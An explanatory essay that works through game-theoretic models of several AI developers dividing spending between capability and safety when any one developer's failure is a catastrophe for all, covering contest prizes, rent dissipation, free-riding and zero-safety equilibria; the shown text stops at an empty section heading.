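# Safety investment by many identical AI developers when any one failure is a catastrophe for all

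## What does the model describe, and what would one developer choose alone?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Many researchers and some industry leaders accept that such a system could cause a catastrophe if its developer built or deployed it unsafely, and the damage would extend beyond that developer. Economists and political scientists study this situation with small mathematical models. In the kind relevant here, each developer decides how much to spend on its system's capability and how much on its safety, and a failure by any one of them is a disaster for all.

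If N identical companies take the place of one, does each become more or less careful, and is the world safer? Ten companies could each be more careful than the lone company was and still, between them, be more likely to cause a disaster. Researchers are still working on these questions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies them through firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the project began with market structure: "Should there be one firm? Should there be many firms?"

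### Six terms

Food stalls in an old wooden market hall can illustrate each idea. *Performance* is how capable a developer's system is, which determines what the developer earns if nothing goes wrong. For a stall, it is how many meals the grill turns out in an hour. *Safety* is whatever a developer buys to make its own system less likely to cause a catastrophe, like a stall's fire extinguisher. The *failure probability* is the chance that a given developer causes the catastrophe, like the chance that a given stall burns the hall down this year.

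An *externality* is an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser has no reason to count. A stallholder who scrapes the grease out of a flue protects every other stall for free, which is a positive externality. A *marginal reward* is the extra reward from one more unit of something. For a stallholder, it could be the amount one more burner adds to the day's takings, which may differ from the average takings per burner. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. If every stallholder shouts their prices, no single stallholder gains by going quiet, though all of them might prefer a quieter hall.

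### Two developers and one risky action

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post by the researcher Mckay Jensen, has a small example with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can act safely or take a risky action. The risky action triples the company's own payoff, but it also brings a one-half chance that everyone ends up with nothing, and the two companies' risks are independent of each other. ShallowMind's expected payoff comes first in each cell:

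| | ClosedAI acts safely | ClosedAI takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowMind acts safely | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| ShallowMind takes the risk | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If only ShallowMind takes the risk, it gets 3 with probability one half, or 1.5 on average, and ClosedAI's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. If both take the risk, both gambles must succeed for either developer to get 3. That happens with probability one quarter, so each gets 0.75 on average.

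If ClosedAI plays safe, ShallowMind gets 1.5 from the risky action and 1 from the safe one. If ClosedAI takes the risk, ShallowMind gets 0.75 from the risky action and 0.5 from the safe one. ShallowMind therefore does better by taking the risk whatever ClosedAI does, and the same is true for ClosedAI. Both take it and get 0.75 each, when they could have had 1 each by playing safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. A company that backs out alone does worse, because it gives up its own tripled payoff and still faces the other's gamble.

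In this example, adding a second company doesn't make either one more reckless. A company with no rival would choose between payoffs of 1 and 1.5, and it would take the risk too. The second company raises the chance of disaster from one half to three quarters because it adds a second *failure point*, a developer whose failure alone is enough to cause the catastrophe. With only two actions to choose from, the table can't show whether a developer becomes somewhat more or somewhat less careful when rivals appear. Showing that requires a model in which safety is a matter of degree.

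### The full model

In the full version N developers choose at the same time. Developer $i$ picks a level of safety $s_i$ and a level of performance $p_i$, and receives

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{s_j}{1+s_j}\right)\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j}\;-\;\left(1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{s_j}{1+s_j}\right)d\;-\;r\,(s_i+p_i).$$

The product is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe. Developer $j$ avoids causing one with probability $s_j/(1+s_j)$, so its failure probability, $q$, is $1/(1+s_j)$. Developers fail independently, so their chances of avoiding a catastrophe multiply. One minus the product is the *total risk*, the chance that at least one developer fails.

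The fraction with $p_i$ on top is a *contest*, in which each developer gets a share of a prize equal to its share of total performance. A developer with 6 units of performance against a rival's 4 gets 60% of the prize. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the fraction as the chance of winning the whole prize, which is equivalent for a developer that cares only about its average payoff. The prize is 1 however capable the systems become.

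The letter $d$ is what a developer loses in a catastrophe on top of the missed prize. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a later post in Jensen's series, defines it as the loss a developer will face or thinks it will face, so a high $d$ can mean that the developer would lose a lot or only that it believes it would. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it affects the developer. The price of one unit of either safety or performance is $r$, which the developer pays whether or not a catastrophe follows.

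The developer chooses an amount of safety, $s$, and its probability of not causing a catastrophe is $s/(1+s)$. This form lets $s$ take any value from zero upwards while keeping the probability between 0 and 1. It also makes $s$ the odds of avoiding a catastrophe. At $s = 1$ the odds are even, and at $s = 9$ they are nine to one, so the failure probability is 10%. Extra safety has diminishing returns. Going from 1 unit to 2 cuts the failure probability from 50% to 33%, while going from 9 to 10 only cuts it from 10% to about 9%. The curve is a convenient assumption, not based on measurements. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

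All the examples use a prize of 1, a loss of $d = 1$ and a unit cost of $r = 0.01$. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the real risk from AI. Suppose two developers each hold 9 units of safety and 5 of performance, levels picked at random that neither would necessarily choose. Both avoid catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each expects half the prize in that case, which is worth 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 on average. Each also loses 0.19 on average to catastrophe and spends 0.14, which leaves an expected payoff of 0.075.

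*Safety and performance with competing managers* identifies two externalities in the formula. A unit of safety raises the product in everyone's payoff, but only the developer that buys it pays. This makes safety a public good, and the usual worry about public goods is that people leave others to buy them. An extra unit of performance instead hurts the other developers, because it raises the buyer's share of the prize and lowers their combined share by the same amount.

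### Where the model comes from

The model descends from work by Robert Trager and co-authors on what they call the safety-performance tradeoff, the idea that a developer willing to accept more risk can field a more capable system. Jensen and colleagues trace that work to a 2021 paper by Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and Nicholas Emery-Xu. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) then presented an interactive version on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which a breakthrough makes AI systems cheap to align with human values and everyone learns of it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before. Part of the explanation is that companies may use the improvement to try to beat each other.

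Researchers in the same circle also applied the tradeoff to governments in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe), which is about states that deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks, and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

Jensen worked through the version with many competing developers in a blog series that opens with *An economic model for AI governance*. That first post models a public, an AI system and the "managers", the organisations that build the AI. The AI may not pursue what its manager wants, and the manager may not want what the public wants. When several managers compete, the model reduces the AI to little more than a chance of failure, a drastic simplification that makes the problem small enough to solve. The research paper with Emery-Xu and Trager uses the same payoff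 formula as its base case, and *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* is Jensen's short summary of that paper.

In the paper, developers buy computing power and turn it into safety and performance, with returns that can rise or fall, and safety may become more expensive as performance grows. In the running example, one unit of spending buys one unit of either, there is no fixed budget, and a more capable system is no harder to make safe. Nothing technical forces a developer to give up safety for performance, so only the payoffs can lead it to choose less safety. This makes the effect of competition easier to isolate.

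*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same basic structure, in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain and a contest allocates the prize. But Gan's laboratories choose how fast to go, with their safety effort fixed.

### One developer on its own

With N = 1 there is nobody to free-ride on and nobody to take a share of the prize from, so both externalities among developers disappear. The lone developer gets the whole prize if it survives, and its payoff in the running example is

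$$\frac{s}{1+s}-\frac{1}{1+s}-0.01\,(s+p)\;=\;1-\frac{2}{1+s}-0.01\,(s+p).$$

The 2 is the developer's *stake in survival*, what it loses if there is a catastrophe: a prize of 1 that it would otherwise have had, plus the loss of 1. Each further unit of safety shaves something off the failure probability, and the developer values that reduction at twice its size. Differentiating gives the marginal benefit of safety, $2/(1+s)^2$. The developer keeps buying until this has fallen to the unit cost:

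$$\frac{2}{(1+s)^2}=0.01,\qquad (1+s)^2=200,\qquad s\approx 13.1.$$

The failure probability is then 1/14.1, or about 7.1%. Raising safety from 12.1 to 13.1 units lowers this probability by 0.54 percentage points, which is worth 0.0108 to the developer and costs 0.01. The developer stops there because one more unit would also cost 0.01 but lower the probability by only 0.47 points, which is worth 0.0093. After the cost of safety, the developer's expected payoff is about 0.73.

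For any loss and any unit cost low enough that the developer buys some safety, the solution is $q=\sqrt{r/(1+d)}$. Because of the square root, the failure probability halves only if the stake in survival is four times as large or safety costs a quarter as much. A developer that loses nothing in a catastrophe beyond the prize ($d = 0$) chooses a failure probability of 10%, so the extra loss of 1 in the running example lowers it by only about three percentage points.

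A developer with no rivals accepts a failure probability as high as 7.1% because reducing it further would cost more than the developer would gain. Getting to 1% would take 99 units of safety at a cost of 0.99, almost the entire prize, and leave the developer with a slightly negative expected payoff. It would choose 1% only if its own loss from a catastrophe were 99 instead of 1. If the public stands to lose that much and the developer does not, even a monopoly invests too little in safety from the public's point of view. The 7.1% is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of competition, but a poor guide to how safe AI ought to be.

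The solution omits $p$ because a lone developer's share of the prize is $p/p$, which equals 1 for any positive amount of performance. Each additional unit costs 0.01 and adds nothing to the reward, so the developer buys only a tiny positive amount, whose cost the figures above treat as zero. Extra performance increases the reward only when there is at least one rival.

This last result depends heavily on the fixed prize. *Safety and performance with competing managers* describes an earlier single-developer version in which a good outcome is worth $p$, the developer's performance, and a bad one $-p$. A developer that cares only about its average payoff then gains from each extra unit of performance whenever its odds of safety are better than even. Jensen and colleagues attach a similar caveat to their finding that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely.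 This need not hold, they write, if developers value performance for its own sake, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner. Unlike the lone developer in the contest, a real monopolist has a reason to increase performance if its customers would pay more for a better system.

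## Why can performance pay more in total when there are many developers?

Whether performance pays more in total when there are more developers depends on how developers earn money and on what is held fixed as their number grows. In the contest, extra performance pays only once a developer has a rival, which suggests that the total rises with the number of developers. If it does, that would be one reason to expect competition to make AI less safe.

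The total here is the *aggregate marginal reward*, which is the sum, across developers, of the extra reward each would earn from one more unit of its own performance, given that there is no catastrophe. This sum can be much larger than what the developers would gain together if they all added a unit.

### Separate markets

Suppose each developer's reward $f(p)$ depends only on its own performance $p$, as with food stalls in ten different towns. Suppose also that returns diminish, so each further unit of performance adds less reward than the one before. One developer's marginal reward is the slope $f'(p)$, and the marginal rewards of N developers with the same performance add up to $N f'(p)$. If the reward is the square root of performance, the marginal reward at $p=1$ is 0.5 for one developer and 5 in total for ten. The total is ten times larger only because there are ten developers, each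 with its own opportunities.

Holding total performance, $P$, constant gives a more informative comparison. A lone developer has a marginal reward of $f'(P)$. If $N$ developers split the same total equally, each has a marginal reward of $f'(P/N)$, which is larger because the reward curve is steeper at lower performance. With 100 units in total and square-root rewards, the marginal reward is 0.05 for a lone developer and about 0.158 for each of ten developers. Nobody else loses when one of the ten improves its performance, so the group's marginal gain is also about 0.158.

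The diminishing returns can also come from production. In the fuller model of Jensen and colleagues, performance is the computing power a developer buys raised to an exponent, because experiments show that neural networks improve roughly this way. In one of their illustrations the exponent is one half, so a developer needs four times the computing power to double its performance. If a given amount of computing power were split among developers with separate markets, each would then get a higher return on its next purchase.

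The equal-total result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit earned the same amount, dividing the total among more developers would leave the marginal reward unchanged. If the reward were the square of performance, the lone developer with 100 units would have a marginal reward of 200, while each of the ten developers with 10 units would have a marginal reward of 20.

### A fixed prize

In the contest, developers sell to the same customers. Developer $i$ gets the share $p_i/P$ of a prize of 1. When it adds performance, its own total goes up, but so does the total it is measured against. Differentiating the share gives

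$$\frac{P-p_i}{P^2}=\frac{(N-1)p}{(Np)^2}=\frac{N-1}{N^2p}$$

when all N developers have the same performance $p$. Adding this up over the N developers gives an aggregate marginal reward of $(N-1)/(Np)$.

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one's marginal reward, 1 unit of performance each | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Aggregate marginal reward, 1 unit each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
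| Each one's marginal reward, 10 units in total | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

If each developer has one unit of performance, the total gain from extra performance, summed across developers, rises with every developer added. Each developer's own gain falls with every developer after the second, because an extra unit matters less when the contest already has ten units than when it has two. If the total is fixed at ten units, each developer's own gain rises as developers are added, because a developer with a tenth of the market can take from the remaining nine tenths, while one with half can take only from the other half.

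All of this reward comes from taking share from rivals, which Gan calls business stealing. If two developers have one unit each and one of them raises its investment to 1.1, its share rises from 50% to 52.4% and the other's falls to 47.6%. If the other then does the same, both are back at 50%, and each has spent another 0.001 at the running example's unit cost of 0.01. Likewise, if ten developers each added a unit, they would pay for ten units and gain no share, even though their aggregate marginal reward is 0.9.

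Economists worked out how much such contestants spend long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The contest is named after Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning favours and privileges. In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, Hillman and Samet link the possible social loss to how the value of the resources contestants use up compares with the value of the prize. When contestants spend as much as the prize is worth, economists call this rent dissipation.

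The running example gives the size of the loss if catastrophe is impossible for the moment. Each developer buys performance until the marginal reward falls to the unit cost, $r$:

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2p}=r,\qquad\text{so total spending is}\quad Nrp=\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Two developers buy 25 units each and together spend half the value of the prize. Ten developers buy only 9 units each, but together they spend 90% of its value. If catastrophe were possible, developers would spend somewhat less, because they collect the prize only if everyone survives.

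A more general version of the contest raises each contestant's effort to a power $R$ before calculating the shares. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* uses this version to examine a postulate associated with Richard Posner, that total spending equals the value of the prize. When $R$ is 1, as in the running example, total spending approaches the value of the prize as developers are added but never reaches it. Because the marginal reward is proportional to $R$, just two developers together spend the full value of the prize when $R$ is 2.

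The power $R$ measures how decisive a small lead is. At $R=2$, a developer with 60% of total performance gets about 69% of the prize. In the model in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, races where small leads matter more are at least as dangerous as races where they matter less, under most parameter values. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to competitive pressure by itself. Two companies whose customers all switch to the slightly better product can face more pressure than ten companies with loyal customers.

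The effect of N doesn't depend on using ratios. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares contests based on the ratio of contestants' efforts with those based on the difference. In the standard difference version, the marginal reward no longer falls as everyone's performance rises, but it still varies with N as $(N-1)/N^2$. Gan uses a difference version in which developers' finish dates replace performance. In Gan's calibration, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

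Business stealing is also the main reason why Gan's developers go so fast. With three developers, each would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by about 0.083. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would require a reduction of only 0.0025. The contest accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. These figures are weak evidence of the effect's real size, because Gan set the sensitivity of the contest so that the developers would put half their computing power into research. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's share.

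These calculations also take the number of contestants as given. In *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007) let potential contestants decide whether to enter before they choose their efforts. They conclude that the usual result, that more of the prize's value is spent competing for it when there are more potential contestants, is far from general. Doubling the number of companies that could build advanced AI might not double the number that try.

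Other models of AI races make similar assumptions about the prize. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed of development. A team that moves 1.5 times as fast as each of its nine rivals would get about 14% of the benefit, instead of the 10% it would get at equal speed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also fixes the benefit in each round, and each company's share shrinks as more companies join or choose the faster, unsafe option. A fixed benefit simplifies the algebra, but it rules out better AI making the whole market larger.

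### A prize that grows with performance

The fixed prize makes the developers' competition zero-sum. *Safety and performance with competing managers* mentions in an aside that the basic idea stays the same without this assumption. To see how far that is true, let the prize be $P^g$, where $P$ is total performance and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. More performance now makes the prize bigger, with diminishing returns, and developers still divide it in proportion to their performance. Developer $i$ receives $p_iP^{g-1}$, and its marginal reward when all developers are equal is

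$$P^{g-1}+(g-1)\,p_i\,P^{g-2}=P^{g-1}\,\frac{N-1+g}{N}.$$

With one developer, the incentive to add performance is $gP^{g-1}$, the amount by which an extra unit increases the prize. With very many developers, it approaches $P^{g-1}$, the average prize per unit. As developers are added, each one's incentive moves from the marginal return towards the average return, which is higher.

Suppose $g=0.5$ and total performance is 100 units, so the prize is 10. An extra unit adds 0.05 to the prize, whichever developer adds it. A lone developer would earn that 0.05 from an extra unit, while each of two developers would earn 0.075, each of five 0.09, and each of ten 0.095. With ten developers, 0.05 of the 0.095 comes from the increase in the prize and 0.045 comes from rivals' shares.

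The same thing happens in a fishery that anyone may enter. The owner of each new boat expects about the average catch, but other boats would otherwise have caught part of it. A single owner of the whole fleet would count only what each boat adds to the total catch, and so would send out fewer boats.

If catastrophe is again impossible and a unit costs 0.01, the lone developer buys 2,500 units. It pays 25 for a prize of 50 and keeps 25. Ten developers together buy 9,025 units, which raises the prize to 95 but costs 90.25, so they keep only 4.75 in total. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, shows that a general version of Tullock's contest also produces wasteful effort, even though each contestant's effort benefits the others by enlarging the prize as well as harming them by reducing their shares. The calculation with ten developers leaves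 out their customers, who might be much better off with the more capable systems.

This version connects the other two. As $g$ approaches 0, the prize stops growing and the formula becomes the one for a fixed prize. At $g=1$, each developer receives its own performance, as it would in a separate market with constant returns, and there is no business stealing. When $g$ is above 1, each developer's work raises the others' rewards, perhaps because one company's advances create customers for all of them. Adding developers while holding total performance fixed then lowers each one's marginal reward, because each ignores the benefit to the rest.

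A growing prize with some business stealing is probably closer to the AI industry than either a fixed prize or separate markets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms choosing their speed of development over time, assumes only that a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Both the fixed prize and the growing prize with $g$ below 1 satisfy this assumption.

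### Performance compared with survival

A larger reward for performance doesn't show that a developer will care less about safety, because its stake in survival also changes with the number of developers. With $N$ developers, that stake is $1/N+d$, where $1/N$ is each developer's expected share of the prize. If $d=1$, the stake falls from 2 with one developer to 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten. If $d=0$, it falls from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.1.

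Dividing the marginal reward in the fixed-prize contest by the stake gives the relative attraction of performance. With one unit of performance each, the ratio is

$$\frac{(N-1)/N^2}{1/N+d}=\frac{N-1}{N(1+Nd)}.$$

| Number of developers | $d=0$ | $d=0.1$ | $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.536 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
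| 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.082 |

The ratio indicates how much performance a developer would give up for a better chance of survival. Consider the performance it would give up to make survival one percentage point more likely, when survival is already likely and leaving aside the cost of performance. With $d=1$, this is about 0.06 units for each of two developers and about 0.12 units for each of ten. With $d=0$ and ten developers, it is only 0.011 units.

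If developers lose nothing beyond the prize, the ratio always rises with their number, because the stake shrinks faster than the marginal reward. If they also lose 1, the stake can't fall below 1 however many developers share the prize, while each developer's marginal reward keeps falling towards zero. The ratio is therefore highest with two or three developers and declines after that.

The exact condition follows from comparing the ratio for N developers with the ratio for N + 1. Adding a developer raises it when

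$$d\,(N^2-N-1)<1.$$

Adding a second developer always raises it. Adding a third raises it only if $d$ is below 1, a fourth only if $d$ is below 0.2, and a tenth only if $d$ is below about 0.014. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) arrives at the same algebra with the loss from catastrophe set to 1 and the prize allowed to vary, and concludes that two competitors are the worst case when the prize is worth less than the loss.

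Polborn considers that a mild assumption. If the prize were worth exactly as much as the loss, someone would be indifferent between the status quo and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that coin toss. This argument is convincing if the decision-makers expect to die in the catastrophe. It is less convincing if the disaster would ruin a company but leave its owners' other wealth intact, or if executives don't believe the danger is real. In those cases $d$ could be close to zero, and the ratio could keep rising well beyond three developers.

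Gan's model gives the same ratio when each developer brings a fixed amount of danger. If the prize is three times what a developer would otherwise keep by surviving, which corresponds to $d=1/3$, the incentive from the contest peaks at three developers. Gan's main version instead divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so each contributes less as their number grows. The reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay then keeps rising, from 0.050 with two developers to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. In the running example, each new developer adds a full source of danger, so the version with a peak applies.

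The ratio also depends on whether developers get smaller as their number grows. If they divide 10 units of performance among them instead of having one unit each, the ratio at $d=1$ is 0.033 with two developers, 0.067 with five and 0.082 with ten. It rises with N for any $d$, because each developer's marginal reward goes up while its stake goes down. This setup is closer to that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts the pool from safety towards speed. In Gan's model, each developer keeps its own computing power as others join. Breaking up one large company and funding a new one can change the ratio in opposite directions.

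In separate markets, adding developers of the same size does not change the ratio, because no developer's reward or stake depends on the others. With the growing prize, when $g=0.5$, $d=1$ and each developer has one unit of performance, the ratio is 0.25 for a lone developer, 0.31 for each of two and 0.23 for each of ten. Here performance is less attractive relative to survival with ten developers than with one, even though the aggregate marginal reward rises from 0.5 to 3.

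A high ratio reduces safety most directly when performance and safety spending come out of the same budget, or when a more capable system costs more to make safe. Neither is true in the running example, so a strong reward for performance leads a developer to spend more on performance without leaving it less to spend on safety. Its safety spending depends on its stake in survival and on how likely the other developers are to avoid a catastrophe.

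## What do N failure points do to the total risk and to each developer's reason to be safe?

Every developer that joins adds another system that could cause the catastrophe. Suppose that each of N developers has the same failure probability, $q$, and that their failures are independent, which may not be true of real developers. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-q)^N$, so the total risk is

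$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk if $q$ = 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Total risk if $q$ = 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| Total risk if $q$ = 7.1% | 7.1% | 13.6% | 30.7% | 52.0% | 76.9% |

When failure is unlikely, the total risk is close to N times $q$. It is a little lower because more than one developer might fail, and a second failure does no further harm. The lone developer in the running example accepts a failure probability of 7.1%. If ten developers each reduced theirs to 5%, the total risk would still be 40%.

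To keep the total risk at 7.1%, five developers would each need a failure probability of about 1.5%. That takes about 68 units of safety each, roughly five times the lone developer's 13.1. Together they would need about 338 units, 26 times as many as the lone developer, at a cost of 3.4, more than three times the value of the prize. Ten developers would need about 136 units each, and together they would spend 103 times as much as the lone developer. The total cost grows roughly with the square of N because each of the N developers has to divide its failure probability by roughly N, which takes roughly N times the safety.

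### What one more unit of safety is worth

Nothing so far says what the developers would choose. Write $\sigma=s/(1+s)$ for a developer's chance of not causing a catastrophe, and suppose all N have the same safety and performance. One more unit of safety is then worth

$$\sigma^{N-1}\times\sigma'(s)\times\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)$$

to the developer that buys it. Here $\sigma'(s)=1/(1+s)^2$ is the amount by which the unit raises the buyer's own chance of avoiding a catastrophe, $\sigma^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the other developers avoid one, and $1/N+d$ is the buyer's stake in survival. The developer keeps buying until the product has fallen to the unit cost, $r$.

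Suppose every developer holds the lone developer's 13.1 units. A further unit costs 0.01 and has these values:

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer that buys it | 0.0100 | 0.0070 | 0.0045 | 0.0028 |
| Value to all developers together | 0.0100 | 0.0139 | 0.0224 | 0.0284 |

With five developers, each one's benefit from its last unit of safety is less than half of what that unit cost, so each has a reason to spend less. But as a group they would gain if each spent more.

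The two rows differ by a factor of N. With five developers and $d=1$, each developer loses 1.2 in a catastrophe and the group loses 6, but a developer investing in safety counts only its own 1.2. Gan finds the same factor in decisions about speed. With no contest for the prize, a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 0.0075, three times the 0.0025 that a common rule would require.

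Extra safety is worth less to the buyer itself for two reasons. With five developers, the buyer's stake is 1.2 instead of 2. There is also a 25% chance that at least one of the other four fails, which would waste the buyer's extra safety. With ten developers, the waste is the larger effect, because the stake has fallen by 45% and the chance that at least one of the other nine fails is 48%. As the number of developers grows, the stake never falls below $d$, but the chance that all the others avoid a catastrophe keeps falling towards zero unless each of them becomes safer.

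### Should more failure points make everyone more careful?

It seems natural that developers should take more care when more things can go wrong. We can test this by finding the common safety level that maximises their combined payoff for a fixed number of developers. At this joint optimum, each developer invests in safety until another unit is worth 0.01 to the whole group.

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
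|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of each at the joint optimum | 13.1 | 15.8 | 21.4 | 27.2 |
| Failure probability of each | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Total risk | 7.1% | 11.6% | 20.5% | 30.3% |

In the running example, the developers should therefore be more careful than a lone developer. Each of the ten would have half the lone developer's probability of failure, but the total risk would still be more than four times as high as with one developer. Reducing it to the lone developer's 7.1% would cost more than the developers as a group would gain.

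The extra care comes from the number of potential victims, though, and has little to do with the number of failure points. Each new developer adds its own potential loss of 1 to what the group has at stake. If $d=0$, the group never has more than the prize of 1 to lose, and the best failure probability for each developer instead rises from 10% with one developer to 10.6% with two and 13.3% with five. More failure points on their own make each developer's safety less valuable, because someone else is more likely to ruin the outcome anyway.

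Each developer's private incentive to be safe weakens in both versions as more developers join. A developer doesn't count the losses of those that joined after it, so their arrival affects its choice only by reducing its share of the prize and raising the chance that others will fail.

This is not true of every model with the same shared danger. When each of Gan's laboratories adds a fixed amount of hazard, the share of computing power that each puts into capability research can fall as the number of laboratories grows, so each goes more slowly. In the calibrated cases, the total risk still rises because this extra care doesn't make up for the added sources of danger.

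### How developers respond to each other's safety

Free-riding often means doing less when someone else does more, but in this formula developers do the opposite. With two developers that share the prize equally, one developer's best choice is

$$s=\sqrt{150\,\sigma_{\text{other}}}-1.$$

The 150 is the stake of 1.5 divided by the unit cost. One developer's best choice is 7.7 units of safety if the other has 1 unit, and so an even chance of failing. It is 9.0 units if the other has 2. When the other developer is safer, survival is more likely to depend on the first developer's own safety, so that safety is worth more.

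A developer responds strongly to a rival's extra safety effort only when the rival has been making little. If the rival goes from 1 unit of effort to 2, the developer adds 1.3 units, but if the rival goes from 9 to 10, the developer adds only 0.06. A developer that is already fairly safe therefore can't expect others to add much effort in response to one more unit of its own.

Other models give different results for how far one developer's restraint spreads to its rivals. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. In Gan's calibration, rivals also slow down, but only partly, and he warns that their response depends on how the prize works and need not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint.

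Economists had worked out much of this for other kinds of system. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) had in mind teams of programmers and administrators whose effort determines whether a computer system works. He builds on a 1983 paper by Hirshleifer and illustrates the problem with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' *total effort*. If attackers come over at its lowest point, it depends on the *weakest link*, the builder who did the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the city's defense depends on the *best shot*.

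When the outcome depends on total effort, each unit of effort from one person replaces a unit from someone else. Varian shows that only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, unless there is a tie. If people are identical, total effort stays the same however many there are, although the total that is best for the group rises with their number.

When safety depends on the weakest link, people match each other's effort. Nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort in the group, and nobody wants to be the lowest if the others have done more, up to a limit set by their own costs and benefits. The equilibria range from no effort up to that limit. If the people are identical, the best of these equilibria is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. Varian finds that larger groups face more risk when people's costs differ, because they are more likely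 to include someone whose cost of effort is very high.

In the AI developers' formula, one developer's safety encourages another's, as with a weakest link. Each developer also invests too little in safety, as with total effort, because one more unit helps everyone even when nobody else adds any. Because the formula multiplies the chances of survival, adding developers with the same failure probability raises the total risk, which it wouldn't with a pure weakest link. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of failure, the total risk is 5% when it depends only on the least careful developer, but 40% when the failures are independent and any one is enough.

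### When nobody buys any safety

Low safety by one developer also discourages the others from investing. If one developer has no safety, its $\sigma$ is zero, so the product of everyone's chances is zero and catastrophe is certain. Any safety that another developer buys then costs money without reducing the risk. Zero safety by everyone is therefore always a Nash equilibrium when there are at least two developers. A lone developer always buys some safety, because its first unit is worth far more than the 0.01 it costs.

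In this equilibrium, each developer expects the others to cause a catastrophe, concludes that its own care is useless, and so behaves as the others expected. Each loses 1 for certain. No developer can improve the outcome alone, although all would gain if they invested in safety together.

If any other developer causes a catastrophe, a developer gains nothing from its own safety or performance, because nobody survives. The formula therefore multiplies the value of both by the chance that all the other developers avoid catastrophe. A developer that expects its rivals to fail has less reason to invest in either, so this expectation doesn't by itself shift money from safety to performance.

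A developer may invest nothing in safety even if its rivals have some. This happens when the others' joint chance of survival is below $r/(1/N+d)$. As the number of developers grows, this can happen with safer rivals. With two developers, the rival would have to be more than 99% likely to fail. With five, it is enough for each of the other four to have a failure probability above 70%, and with ten, above 41%.

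Jensen and colleagues searched for equilibria numerically and report that they rarely found more than one, unless payoffs jumped at some point. They do mention extreme cases in which developers might prefer not to produce at all. A numerical search can easily miss the zero-safety equilibrium, particularly with two developers, because developers converge to it only when they start out extremely unsafe.

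The zero-safety equilibrium depends partly on a harsh assumption in the formula, that a developer that spends nothing on safety is certain to fail. If such a developer instead has an even chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so that $\sigma=(1+s)/(2+s)$, zero safety is no longer an equilibrium with two to five developers, because the first unit of safety spending is worth more than it costs. With six or more developers, zero safety is still an equilibrium, and the total risk there is at least 98%.

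It would also help if one developer invested first and the others could see it. Varian shows that when people whose security depends on the weakest link act in turn, and each sees the earlier choices, only the equilibrium with the highest security survives. The same logic gets two developers out of the zero-safety trap in the running example. If one moves first and buys 11 units of safety, it can expect the other to buy about 10.7, which leaves both far better off than a certain loss of 1.

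### Interdependent security

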